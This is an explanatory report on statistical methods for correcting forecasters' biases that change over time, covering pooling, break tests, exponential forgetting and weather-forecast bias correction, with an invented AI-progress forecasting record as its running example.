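# Time-varying expert bias and the discounting of older forecasting track records

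## What a forecasting track record measures and how it goes out of date

A forecasting track record is a list of someone's past forecasts, each paired with what happened. Readers use these records to decide whom to trust and to adjust new forecasts. If an economist's inflation forecasts have been half a percentage point too high for years, a reader can subtract half a point from the next one. This correction, which statisticians call recalibration, helps only while the old tendency lasts, and such tendencies change over time.

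*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate the risk that criminals will use a large language model to build malware. An analyst splits the scenario into steps and asks experts for the numbers that data can't supply, such as the probability that a crime group could write a certain kind of malware if its model could solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. The procedure includes simple calibration exercises because specialists in a field often have little practice with probabilities.

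Suppose the analyst also knows how one of these experts did on two dozen resolved questions about AI progress. The expert made most of those forecasts before the field changed. Should the analyst adjust the expert's new forecast based on this record, and by how much?

Nobody has a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can), because it has not arrived. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Any record an analyst uses to correct a predicted arrival date therefore has to come from nearer-term and narrower questions.

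### Error, bias and noise

A positive forecast error means that the forecaster expected more progress than occurred. For quantities that rise with progress, such as test scores, the error is the forecast minus the outcome. An expert who expects AI systems to score 50% on a test by a certain date, when they score 70%, has an error of −20 points. For dates, the error is the outcome minus the forecast, because a later date means slower progress. An expert who predicts a milestone for 2035 that arrives in 2030 has an error of −5 years.

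Sign conventions for forecast errors vary. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the outcome from the forecast, as this report does. Green and Tashman (2009), in *Percentage Error*, recall an earlier survey in which forecasters gave them good arguments for both orders. Anyone who combines records from several sources needs to check the convention first, because a correction with the wrong sign doubles the error instead of removing it.

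Bias is the average error a forecaster would make on many questions of one kind at one time. The average of the recorded errors is only an estimate of this bias. The part of each error that isn't bias is noise, which moves individual forecasts up or down with no usable pattern.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between bias and noise with two tosses of a fair coin. The right probability of two heads is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36, which is too high in every round. This is bias, and an observer who has seen enough rounds can correct for it. A second forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 0 or 0.5 accordingly. These forecasts average 0.25, so there is no bias to correct, though most of them are poor. A third forecaster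 knows the result of the first toss and also says 0 or 0.5. Variation in someone's forecasts can therefore be a sign of knowledge as well as of noise. The paper adds that telling bias from noise takes many events and is arguably impossible with only one.

An overconfident forecaster states probabilities that are too extreme. For example, events given a 90% chance might happen 80% of the time, and events given a 10% chance might happen 20% of the time. These errors can cancel out, leaving an average error of zero. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, therefore separates the overall bias from the bias within each range of forecast values.

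### Log scales

Subtracting the outcome from the forecast works badly for quantities that grow by multiples. If a quantity reaches 100, a forecaster who expected 200 and one who expected 50 were both wrong by a factor of two, but their errors are +100 and −50. Percentage errors don't fully solve this, because forecasters disagree about what to divide by, which was the subject of Green and Tashman's second survey. The error in the forecast of 200 is 100% of the outcome but 50% of the forecast. Taking the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome avoids this choice and gives errors of +0.69 and −0.69.

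Percentages and probabilities also have a floor and a ceiling, so a ten-point correction that turns 50% into 60% would turn 95% into 105%. The usual remedy is to make the correction in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), also written logit(p). The corrected probability then stays between 0 and 1, however large the correction. Moving from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, which adds 0.41 in log-odds. Adding the same amount to 95% raises it to 96.6%, as the odds go from 19 to 1 to 28.5 to 1.

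### Correcting probabilities with a shift and a stretch

When the outcome is a number, an analyst can measure the forecast's error on each question directly. A single yes-or-no question provides much less information, because events given a 70% probability should fail to happen three times in ten even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If a forecaster says 70% each time and the events are independent, it takes about 84 questions for a gap of ten percentage points between the stated and observed rates to reach two standard errors.

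*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a simulation of the same problem, with a hidden true probability and several kinds of evidence about it. The final outcomes were the least biased evidence but also the noisiest. Market forecasts made when the question opened had the least noise and the most bias.

Analysts therefore fit one correction across many resolved questions at once. The standard form is a straight line in log-odds:

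logit(corrected p) = a + c · logit(stated p)

The number a shifts every forecast up or down, and c stretches forecasts away from 50% or pulls them toward it. Setting a = 0 and c = 1 leaves forecasts unchanged. The analyst picks the values of a and c that make the observed outcomes most probable. If "yes" always means more progress, a must be negative to correct a forecaster who expects too much progress, so its sign is opposite to that of the bias. To correct overconfidence, c must be below 1.

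Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted this line to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet on events. Political prices on Kalshi between two days and a month before the outcome had a slope of 1.83, so they were too close to 50%. Assuming a shift of zero, a price of 70 cents becomes a probability of about 83%. Weather prices in the last hour were too far from 50%, with a slope of 0.69. Under the same assumption, a price of 90 cents becomes a probability of about 82%.

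The symbols vary between papers. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses log δ for the shift and γ for the slope of the same line. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a coefficient κ below 1 means the expert is overconfident, and the model makes that expert's forecasts less extreme. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), overconfident forecasters instead have a coefficient b above 1. Multiplying the well-calibrated belief by b gives the stated belief, and c reverses this, so c is roughly 1/b.

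The same 2014 paper illustrates how thin individual records can be. More than 2,300 people forecast 166 geopolitical events over about a year and a half, and the typical forecaster made one forecast per question. The authors judged that too little to estimate each person's bias well, so they estimated one bias figure for each level of self-rated expertise. Estimating a forecaster's bias partly from the errors of similar forecasters is called pooling.

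A large number of forecasts can also be misleading. Le had data on tens of millions of trades, but trades on the same event share its outcome. Accounting for this made the standard errors about 50 times as large as they would be if each trade were treated as independent. Ten forecasts by one expert about one product launch likewise provide much less evidence than ten forecasts about ten launches.

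### More data or fresher data

The formula uses one a and one c for the whole record. Le leaves open whether the market patterns are stable over time, and in at least one field with long records, the bias changed. According to *Experts' earning forecasts*, the bias in stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings three months ahead was very strong in the early 1990s, nearly vanished in 1993–95, grew again during the internet bubble, and has been small since 2003. Someone who estimated the bias in 1992 and applied that estimate in 1994 would have corrected for an error that analysts had mostly stopped making. But if they had then discarded the early record, they would have lost a useful warning that the bias could return.

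Old errors are worth having because averages of few observations are unreliable. The meteorologists' guide states the dilemma in general terms: larger samples give more reliable statistics, but pooling unlike periods can hide changes in performance. A little algebra shows where the balance lies. Take m old errors from a time when the bias was b₁, and n recent ones from a time when it is b₂, with independent noise of variance σ² throughout. The average of the recent errors alone has an expected squared miss of

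σ²/n

and the average of all the errors has one of

[m/(m+n)]² · (b₁ − b₂)² + σ²/(m+n).

The second term is smaller than σ²/n, and that is the gain from the old data. The first term is the price, and it grows with the square of the change in bias. The full average wins when

(b₁ − b₂)² < σ² · (1/m + 1/n).

With twenty old errors, four recent ones and σ = 1, the full average is more accurate than the average of recent errors alone if the bias has moved by less than about 0.55. With twenty recent errors instead of four, the limit drops to about 0.32. So old data help most just after a small change in bias, when recent data are scarcest.

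Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved that in regression models it can be best to keep some data from before a break, even when the forecaster knows that the break happened. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the noise grew at the break, since the older observations are then less noisy.

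In practice, the analyst has to estimate b₁ − b₂ from the same few recent errors whose unreliability made the older ones attractive. Econometricians have rules for choosing how far back to go, and these can work well. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), choosing the window lost little accuracy when nothing had changed, and cut the relative root-mean-square forecast error by at least 0.28 when there had been a break or a gradual shift. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) illustrates a similar rule with 250 observations on each side of a break. The long window gives an average halfway between the old mean and the new one, which is wrong for both periods, and the rule drops the older half if the gap between the means is large enough. That decision is fairly safe with 250 recent observations but close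 to a guess with four.

### What changes when a bias changes

An expert's average error can change for three different reasons, and an analyst who knows which one applies can often still use part of the record.

A track record can go out of date because the forecaster changes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues studied forecasting tournaments in which probability training, teamwork and the tracking of talent all improved accuracy, mostly by reducing noise. A forecaster can therefore become noticeably more accurate while keeping much the same bias, and the old average error is then still a fair guide to that bias.

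A panel's membership may also change while its individual members forecast as they did before. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warn that the average of a survey panel mixes changes of mind with changes in who answers, and they recommend following individuals or sub-panels with fixed membership. The warning applies to AI surveys too. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys one year apart. The medians alone don't show how much of that shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from a different set of respondents.

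Finally, the thing being forecast may change, as AI may have done when chatbots arrived. An expert who always expects test scores to rise by five points a year has an error of +2 in years when they rise by three, but −7 when progress speeds up and they rise by twelve. The error changes sign even though the expert reasons exactly as before. Such a change also makes every forecaster's old errors doubtful at once, whereas retraining one expert leaves colleagues' records intact. But colleagues' recent errors then become informative, because they all faced the same new conditions.

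### An invented record and five ways to read it

We can compare methods on the same invented record, in which an expert has made 24 forecasts of AI progress. The first 20 errors average +1 and the last four average −1, and the noise in each error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are natural logarithms of forecast over outcome, the early forecasts were typically about 2.7 times too high and the recent ones about 2.7 times too low. The early average has a standard error of 0.22 and the recent one 0.5. The expert now makes a 25th forecast.

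One view is that the bias is constant or nearly constant, so the analyst should average all 24 errors and subtract the average from the new forecast. A second is that recent errors deserve more weight, and that a simple and robust way to do this is to multiply the weight of each past error at every step by a fixed number below 1, called the forgetting factor. A third is that the bias is a hidden quantity that drifts, so the analyst should model the drift and use the data to estimate how fast the old errors should fade. A fourth is that the bias changed suddenly, so the first twenty errors should count for little or nothing. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) reports that frequent small changes call for weights that decline roughly exponentially, that a single break calls for one constant weight before it and another after it, and that no fully satisfactory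 way of choosing the weights seems to exist. The fifth view is that the analyst should leave the new forecast alone, because the expert has seen the same errors and has probably adjusted for them already.

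## Using the whole record to estimate one constant bias

Treating bias as constant is the simplest of the five approaches, and it can be sensible even for an analyst who doubts that the bias is constant. Forecasting records are short and their errors are noisy, so discarding old errors often reduces accuracy more than ignoring a modest change in bias would.

### How many errors it takes to find a bias

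Suppose each error equals the bias b plus independent noise with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error of the estimated bias:

standard error = σ/√n

A bias of half a noise standard deviation is two standard errors from zero when 0.5σ = 2σ/√n, which gives n = 16. With 16 forecast errors, the analyst would detect this bias only half the time, because the average error is as likely to fall below the true bias as above it. An 80% chance of detection requires about 32 errors.

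An analyst can reasonably correct for a bias before detecting it with confidence, but only with enough past errors to estimate it. Without a correction, the next forecast has an expected squared error of σ² + b². Subtracting the average of n past errors removes b² but adds σ²/n, because the average is itself uncertain. The correction therefore helps only if n is greater than σ²/b², which is 4 for a bias of half a noise standard deviation. For a bias of that size, a correction based on only the last four errors gains nothing on average, since the expected squared error is 1.25σ² either way. With 24 errors and an unchanged bias, the correction lowers it to 1.04σ². The average of four errors also has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, compared with less than 1% for the average of 24.

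### Changes too small to act on

Economists have much longer records than AI forecasters do, and even they often do better by ignoring a change. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test for this decision. The usual tests look for evidence of any change at all. Theirs looks for evidence of a change so large that the data since the break would give a better forecast than the full sample. For a simple average of m old and n recent errors, with a break date known in advance, the test statistic is

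W = (old average − recent average)² / [σ²(1/m + 1/n)]

The analyst keeps the whole record unless W is above 7.00, at the 5% significance level. The threshold in the usual test is 3.84.

*Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) applied a version for unknown break dates to 130 American economic and financial series, using rolling ten-year windows. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated. Forecasts that allowed only for these breaks were substantially more accurate than those that allowed for every break the standard test found. The series are economic data, not records of human error, but the trade-off between bias and noise is the same.

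Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, tested constant corrections on human forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey whose members join and leave over time. Their corrected forecast is α + β × (the average forecast). They estimated α and β from all the earlier data, starting with 30 forecasts and adding each new one, then used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose between the corrected and the plain average. This procedure beat the plain average for close to half of 14 economic variables, including consumer prices and unemployment. Most of the more elaborate methods did worse than the plain average.

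In their simulations, correcting the plain average when it was already the best possible forecast raised the mean squared error by at most about 5%. Turnover in the survey did more harm to methods that required a minimum history from each forecaster, because those methods had to drop people with short records. These results support making a correction, but they don't show whether a shorter window would have worked even better, because the authors estimated every correction on the growing record.

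### Borrowing from other forecasters

Pooling can make a short record more useful. Suppose forecasters' biases vary around a group mean μ with variance τ². The analyst then has two estimates of one person's bias. The person's own average error has variance σ²/n, and the group mean misses the person's bias with variance τ². Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the smallest expected squared miss:

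estimated bias = w × (own average) + (1 − w) × μ

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

A forecaster's own record counts as much as the group's once it contains σ²/τ² errors. Insurers use the same weighting to set premiums for customers with few past claims.

For example, a forecaster might have three errors that average +1.0, in a group whose mean bias is +0.3. If σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, then σ²/τ² = 4, so the forecaster's own average gets a weight of 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43, and the estimated bias is 0.43 × 1.0 + 0.57 × 0.3 = +0.60. The expected squared miss of this estimate is 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the forecaster's own average and 0.25 for the group mean. If biases varied more across forecasters, with τ = 1, the weight on the forecaster's own average would rise to 0.75.

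A related result does not require the biases to come from a common distribution. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, review an estimator that James and Stein published in 1961. When three or more averages are estimated together, it has a lower total expected squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers only the total, so pooling can make the estimate worse for a forecaster whose bias is very unlike everyone else's.

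Pooling recent errors across colleagues also reduces the need to keep old ones. Four recent errors from each of ten colleagues make 40, which could replace a long history if the errors were independent. They aren't independent if the colleagues all answered the same questions.

### Constant biases in a geopolitical tournament

Satopää and colleagues' 2014 tournament model pools forecasters as fully as possible by giving everyone in a group the same bias. The 2,365 participants came from professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Between September 2011 and May 2013, they forecast 166 yes-or-no questions, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify the expansion of the European bailout fund by a certain date. They rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The median question was open for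 72 days and received forecasts from nearly 700 people.

For each question, the model has two equations:

Yᵢₜ = bⱼXₜ + vᵢₜ

Xₜ = γXₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Yᵢₜ is the forecast of expert i on day t, in log-odds. Xₜ is the crowd's unseen belief, which represents the log-odds of the event given all the information available that day. The coefficient bⱼ is the bias of expertise group j and multiplies the belief. If the crowd's belief is 80% and a group's b is 0.8, the group's typical forecast is about 75%. The terms v and u are random noise, and a γ above 1 pushes the belief toward certainty as the question nears its end.

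The crowd's belief can therefore change daily with the news, while each group's bias stays constant across days and questions. The authors did not estimate individual biases because there were too few forecasts per person and it was unclear how anyone could check the estimates. They did sketch an extension in which individual biases vary around the group's value, much as in the pooling formula.

The forecasts alone can't determine the size of the biases. If every b doubled and every X halved, the model would fit the forecasts equally well. The authors therefore estimated the model in two steps:

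1. They set the middle group's b to 1 and estimated everything else from the forecasts, without using the outcomes. They did this by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws each unknown from its probability distribution given the current values of the others. A Kalman filter, a step-by-step rule for tracking an unseen changing quantity, handled days with few or no forecasts.
2. They divided every X by a single number β and multiplied every b by it. They chose the β that gave the crowd's probabilities the best score against the known outcomes.

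Disagreement between groups determines their biases relative to one another, so all the outcomes can be used to estimate a single number. In simulations with true values of b between 0.25 and 4, the estimates were off by 0.17 on average when β was chosen with a logarithmic score. The simulated biases were constant, so the simulations tested the method under its own assumptions.

To compare the model with other methods, the authors split the real questions into ten sets. They fitted each method that needed training to nine sets and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every set had been used for testing. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

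| Method | Average over days | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant group biases, β chosen by logarithmic score | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Constant group biases, β chosen by Brier score | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Constant group biases, beliefs and β estimated together | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Same belief model, no bias correction | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Moving average in log-odds, with group biases | 0.102 | 0.090 |
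| Moving average, recalibrated with a beta curve | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| Moving average, no recalibration | 0.111 | 0.102 |

The moving averages give less weight to older forecasts on the same question. They don't fade old errors in anyone's track record.

The first and fourth rows give the most useful comparison because their models differ only in the bias correction. The correction lowered the score by about 8% when each question counted equally and by about 4% when each day did. These gains are modest and scores varied widely between questions, so the order of the top three methods means little. The version that estimated beliefs and β together did best on questions open for 30 days or less, scoring 0.052 against 0.055 for the overall winner. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, which often improves scores on easy questions.

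All five groups were underconfident, with b below 1, and the most expert group was the least underconfident. Satopää and colleagues warn against reading this as a finding about individuals. Averaging the forecasts of well-calibrated people who each know different things can produce a crowd forecast that is too close to 50%. An analyst who used a group's b to make one expert's forecasts more extreme could be correcting an error that the expert doesn't make.

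The test also can't show how well the assumption of constant bias holds over time. Each method was trained on nine-tenths of the questions regardless of date, so its training data usually included questions from both before and after those it was tested on. The results support applying a bias estimate to other questions from the same 19 months, but they are much weaker evidence for applying it several years later.

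### The invented record

In the invented record, the 24 errors average (20 × 1 − 4 × 1)/24 = +0.67. If the bias were constant, the standard error would be 0.20, so the average would look like a well-established tendency to expect too much progress. The analyst would subtract 0.67 from the logarithm of the new forecast, which roughly halves the forecast.

But the last four errors average −1. If that is the expert's bias now, the correction has the wrong sign, and the new forecast would typically be too low by a factor of 5.3 instead of 2.7. The expected squared error would be 3.8, compared with 2 for leaving the forecast alone and 1.25 for correcting it with just the last four errors. Pooling the expert's errors with those of colleagues wouldn't help if most of the colleagues' errors were old too.

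The test for a break at a known date gives W = 2²/0.3 = 13.3, well above the threshold of 7.00, which favours dropping the early errors. An analyst who picked the date after looking at the errors would need a higher threshold. The result also depends on the four recent errors being independent. If they all came from a single surprise, they would count as one error and W would fall to 3.8.

How often can this kind of failure happen before the full average stops being the better policy? Suppose that a fraction p of records contain a shift of size Δ just before the last n errors, and that the rest contain no shift. Averaged over all these records, the full average has a smaller expected squared miss than the recent errors alone when

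p × Δ² < σ²(1/m + 1/n)

With 20 old errors, four recent ones and σ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.3. The full average therefore does better if fewer than 7.5% of records contain a shift of two noise standard deviations, as in the invented record, or if fewer than 30% contain a shift of one. Using the whole record works best in fields where large shifts are rare, recent errors are few, and noise is high compared with the usual changes in bias.

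This calculation averages over many records, which is most reassuring when shifts affect different experts at different times. If the whole field changes, the corrections can all fail at once.

The 7.5% limit also applies only before the analyst has looked at the errors. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 7.5% chance to a shift of two standard deviations, equally likely in either direction, and otherwise expects no shift. Seeing these 24 errors, and treating them as independent, should raise the analyst's probability of a shift to about 97%.

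## Fading old errors at a set rate

In the invented record, the plain average would not return to zero until the expert had made 20 errors at the new level, one for each old error. An analyst who suspects that the bias has changed, but doesn't know when or by how much, can speed this up by giving each error less weight as it ages. The usual way is exponential forgetting. With a forgetting factor λ, the latest error has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, and an error k steps old λ^k. The estimated bias is the weighted average

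estimated bias = (e₀ + λe₁ + λ²e₂ + …) / (1 + λ + λ² + …)

where e₀ is the latest error and e₁ the one before it. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain average, and a λ close to zero leaves little except the latest error.

Once the record is long, the analyst can update the estimate without going back to the old errors:

new estimate = λ × (old estimate) + (1 − λ) × (latest error)

With λ = 0.9, each new error moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that error.

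### How much of the record remains

The half-life h is the number of steps after which an error has lost half its weight. Solving λ^h = ½ gives h = ln 2 / (−ln λ).

The total weight of a long record is S = 1 + λ + λ² + ⋯. Multiplying this sum by λ removes its first term, so λS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − λ).

The effective sample size takes one more step. If every error has independent noise with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)². The squared weights are 1, λ², λ⁴ and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − λ²). The variance is therefore

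σ² × (1 − λ)²/(1 − λ²) = σ² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

A plain average of n errors has variance σ²/n, so the average of the faded record is as precise as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) errors.

| λ | Half-life, in errors | Total weight | Effective sample size, long record | Effective sample size, 24 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 19 | 16.2 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 50 | 99 | 23.5 |

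The total weight, 1/(1 − λ), is easy to confuse with the effective sample size. At λ = 0.99 the total weight is 100, while the formula above gives an effective sample size of 199. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, call the total weight the effective window size. The effective sample size describes the noise in the estimate if the bias is constant and all errors are equally noisy. The total weight is the right measure when an old error is treated as a less precise measurement of today's bias, with noise variance σ²/λ^k. An analyst who fades errors and also pools them with those of colleagues should use the total weight in place of n in the pooling formula.

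The last column of the table shows the risk of borrowing a rate from a field with long records. At λ = 0.98, a record of 24 errors is worth 23.5 equally weighted ones, so the analyst hardly discounts the old errors.

### Fading by date or by question

A step can be one resolved question or one unit of calendar time, and the choice matters when questions resolve at uneven intervals. Suppose six questions resolve in the same week. If the analyst counts by question with λ = 0.8, the last one on the list gets about three times the weight of the first, although their order is arbitrary. If the analyst fades errors by date instead, with a half-life of H years, an error that is t years old has a weight of 2^(−t/H), so all six count almost equally.

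When errors fade by date, a three-year break in forecasting leaves the weighted average of a forecaster's errors unchanged, because every weight shrinks by the same factor. The total weight does fall. With a half-life of one year, it would drop from 5 to 0.625, for example. The break therefore affects the bias estimate only if the analyst also pulls that estimate toward something else, such as the group's mean bias. If σ²/τ² = 4, as in the earlier pooling example, the weight on the forecaster's own average falls from 0.56 to 0.14.

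The analyst also has to decide whether to measure an error's age from the date of the forecast or the date of the outcome. The error in a 2021 forecast about 2026 becomes known in 2026, when the judgement behind it is already five years old. If the concern is that the forecaster has changed since making the forecast, counting from the forecast date is usually safer. Even the newest errors in long-range forecasts then start with a low weight.

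### The invented record at several rates

We apply fading to the invented record, counting by question and treating the first 20 errors as +1 and the last four as −1. The third column of the table below gives the expected squared error of the next corrected forecast if the true bias moved from +1 to −1 before the last four errors. The fourth column gives the expected squared error for a record of the same length in which the bias never changed.

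| λ | Estimated bias | Expected squared error, bias changed | Expected squared error, bias constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | 3.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.98 | +0.60 | 3.6 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | +0.25 | 2.6 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.19 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | −0.74 | 1.3 | 1.25 |

At λ = 0.9 the estimate still has the wrong sign, so correcting the forecast raises its expected squared error above 2, the value without correction. At λ = 0.8 the sign is right but the correction is much too small. The sign changes at about λ = 0.845, where the last four errors make up half the total weight.

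The table nevertheless supports fading. If the bias never changed, using λ = 0.8 instead of the plain average raises the expected squared error by only about 7%. If the bias did change, the same choice halves it, and the analyst doesn't have to work out when or how the bias changed. But smoothly declining weights always mix some old errors with the new ones, so the protection is incomplete. An analyst who knew the date of this change would do better using only the last four errors, which gives an expected squared error of 1.25.

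### Daily corrections to weather forecasts

Weather centres get a new error every day for each place and forecast range, unlike expert forecasters. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) has used exponential forgetting, which it calls a "decaying average", since 2006. It applies the update formula above, with w = 1 − λ as the weight on the latest error.

Cui, Toth and colleagues compared weights of 1%, 2% and 10% in *The Trade-off in Bias Correction between Using the Latest Analysis/Modeling System* and found that 2% worked best in most regions and seasons. A 2% weight corresponds to λ = 0.98 and a half-life of about 34 days. Chuang, of NCEP's modelling centre, describes it as using roughly the past 50 to 60 days of information, which is close to the total weight of 50. In a year of forecasts of atmospheric pressure patterns over the northern hemisphere, the correction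 reduced errors during the first week and came close to a benchmark that used errors from both before and after each forecast. In the second week, it increased the root-mean-square error.

The same study compared this short memory with a very long one. Meteorologists had rerun an older weather model, unchanged, over 25 years of past weather, so they could estimate its bias from a large archive. The older model's raw short-range errors were about 50% larger than the current model's. Yet after day 10, its corrected probability forecasts were better than those of the current model with the decaying-average correction. A large archive helps most at long range, where single errors are noisy. But nobody can rerun today's expert through the past, so an expert's old errors come from the knowledge and habits the expert had at the time.

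Glahn (2014), in *Determining an Optimal Decay Factor for Bias-Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, shows that forgetting old errors too fast can make forecasts less accurate. Glahn corrected US temperature and dew point forecasts at 1,319 stations, up to 11 days ahead, with weights of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. In the central United States, 11-day temperature forecasts for the cool season were about 3°F too low on average, and a weight of 0.05 reduced this to about 0.6°F. Over the whole country in that season, the largest weight removed the most bias. But only the weights of 0.025 and 0.05 consistently reduced the average absolute error, by about 0.3°F for short-range dew point forecasts and by less at long range. With the two larger weights, cool-season temperature forecasts more than six days ahead were less accurate than uncorrected ones.

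At Appleton, Minnesota, forecasts were too low for the first few days of October 2011. With a weight of 0.1, the correction peaked at 2.5°F, but only after the run of low forecasts had ended. A correction that responds quickly to a real change in bias also responds quickly to a few unusual days, and then adjusts later forecasts that don't need it.

The method is still in use. The National Weather Service (2026) announced that, starting July 28, 2026, its National Blend of Models, which combines several weather models, would give older days less weight when correcting temperatures and dew points.

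### Choosing λ from past forecasts

Analysts usually choose λ by testing candidate values on past forecasts. For each candidate, they go through the forecasts in order, correct each one using only the errors that came before it, and add up the squared errors that remain. They then choose the λ with the lowest total. Using only earlier errors makes the test resemble the real task.

Replaying the invented record shows how much the choice of λ can depend on a few errors. After the first 20 errors, the expected total is 22.5 for the plain average, 23.2 for λ = 0.8 and 25.1 for λ = 0.6, so just before the bias changes, the analyst would probably choose little or no forgetting. After all 24, the expected totals are 40.7, 36.9 and 36.2, which reverses the order. The last three errors cause this reversal, because every candidate misses the first error after the change by about the same amount. Noise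 in those three errors alone could shift the gap between the plain average and λ = 0.8 by about 2 in either direction, which is more than the gap between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.6.

Choosing a rate this way therefore has the same weakness as estimating the bias. The replay finds the rate that would have worked best so far, but that rate may suit a calm period that is now over. Glahn could compare rates across more than a thousand stations, but an analyst with one expert's record has to bring in outside judgement about, for example, how long a typical bias in the field has lasted.

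### Fading past scores to weight forecasters

An analyst with several forecasters can also fade their past scores to give more weight to those who did well recently. The National Weather Service (2026) explained in a webinar that the National Blend of Models gives more weight to recently successful models too. This weighting is easy to mistake for bias correction, but fading scores changes only how much each forecast contributes to a combination, whereas fading errors changes the individual forecast.

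Raftery and colleagues developed a widely used version called dynamic model averaging. It begins with a probability for each model, representing how likely that model is to be the best one at the moment. Two steps follow each time:

1. Before the next outcome, raise every probability to a power α slightly below 1 and rescale them to add up to 1. This moves them closer together.
2. After the outcome, multiply each probability by the probability that the model had given to what happened, and rescale again.

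Suppose forecaster A has a weight of 90% and forecaster B 10%. A then gives an event a 30% chance, B gives it 90%, and it happens. Without forgetting, the odds in A's favour fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so A's weight becomes 75%. With α = 0.9, forgetting first lowers the odds to 7.2 to 1 and the update then lowers them to 2.4 to 1, so A's weight becomes 71%. Repeating these steps gives exponential forgetting again, because the logarithm of the odds between two forecasters is a sum of their past score differences, in which a difference k steps old has weight α^k.

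The method also uses a forgetting factor λ inside each model to update its coefficients, which is equivalent to assuming that they drift. Raftery and colleagues tested it on a mill that rolls metal strip thinner. Sensors measured the strip's thickness only 24 samples after it left the rollers, so the forecasts relied on slightly old data, much as a forecaster's record does while questions remain open. With both factors at 0.99, almost all of the gain from combining 17 models came in the unstable opening stretch, when conditions were changing. The mean squared error there was 68.9, against 77.5 for the best of the three models used previously. Over the remaining 18,858 samples, the figures were 20.6 and 20.7.

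Forgetting also had a drawback in their simulations. When the correct model never changed, it was the most probable model only 73% of the time, because the method keeps discounting older evidence that supports it. The 95% intervals for one coefficient contained its constant true value 99.6% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

Zhao, Xie and West (2015), in *Dynamic Dependence Networks*, applied the same power step, which they call power discounting, to 13 daily series of exchange rates, commodity prices and share indices. They treated α as unknown and used the data to compare values between 0.95 and 1. The data clearly ruled out α = 1, but even almost 3,000 days of observations barely distinguished between values in the range 0.95 to 0.995. Forecast errors were smallest toward the low end of this range, and investments based on five-day forecasts earned the highest returns with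 values of 0.96 to 0.98.

*A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (Bernaciak and Griffin, 2022) generalises the method to any measure of performance, including investment returns, and adds a second layer to handle the choice of α. The first layer combines the forecasters separately under each of a dozen rates. The second layer scores these combinations, fades the scores as they age, and gives more weight to the rates that have worked well lately.

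They simulated 20 forecasters who each assumed a different fixed level for a quantity whose true level jumped between −1, 0 and 1. On a logarithmic score, where higher is better, averaging without forgetting scored −4.34 because it settled permanently on one forecaster. Dynamic model averaging with a forgetting rate chosen on the first 250 of about 2,000 steps scored −0.50, and the two-layer version scored −0.42. The two-layer version's average α was close to 1 in calm periods and fell when the level jumped.

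All these weighting schemes use positive weights that add up to 1, so their combined forecast can't be above the highest model's forecast or below the lowest. When Bernaciak and Griffin combined four models to forecast US inflation, the models sometimes all erred in the same direction, and no choice of α could remove the shared error. A competing method without this restriction scored 0.06, compared with −0.02 for the best single model, and on six dates its forecast was higher than all four models' forecasts. If AI experts all underestimate progress, giving more weight to the least mistaken expert will likewise leave much of the bias in place.

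### Several rates at once

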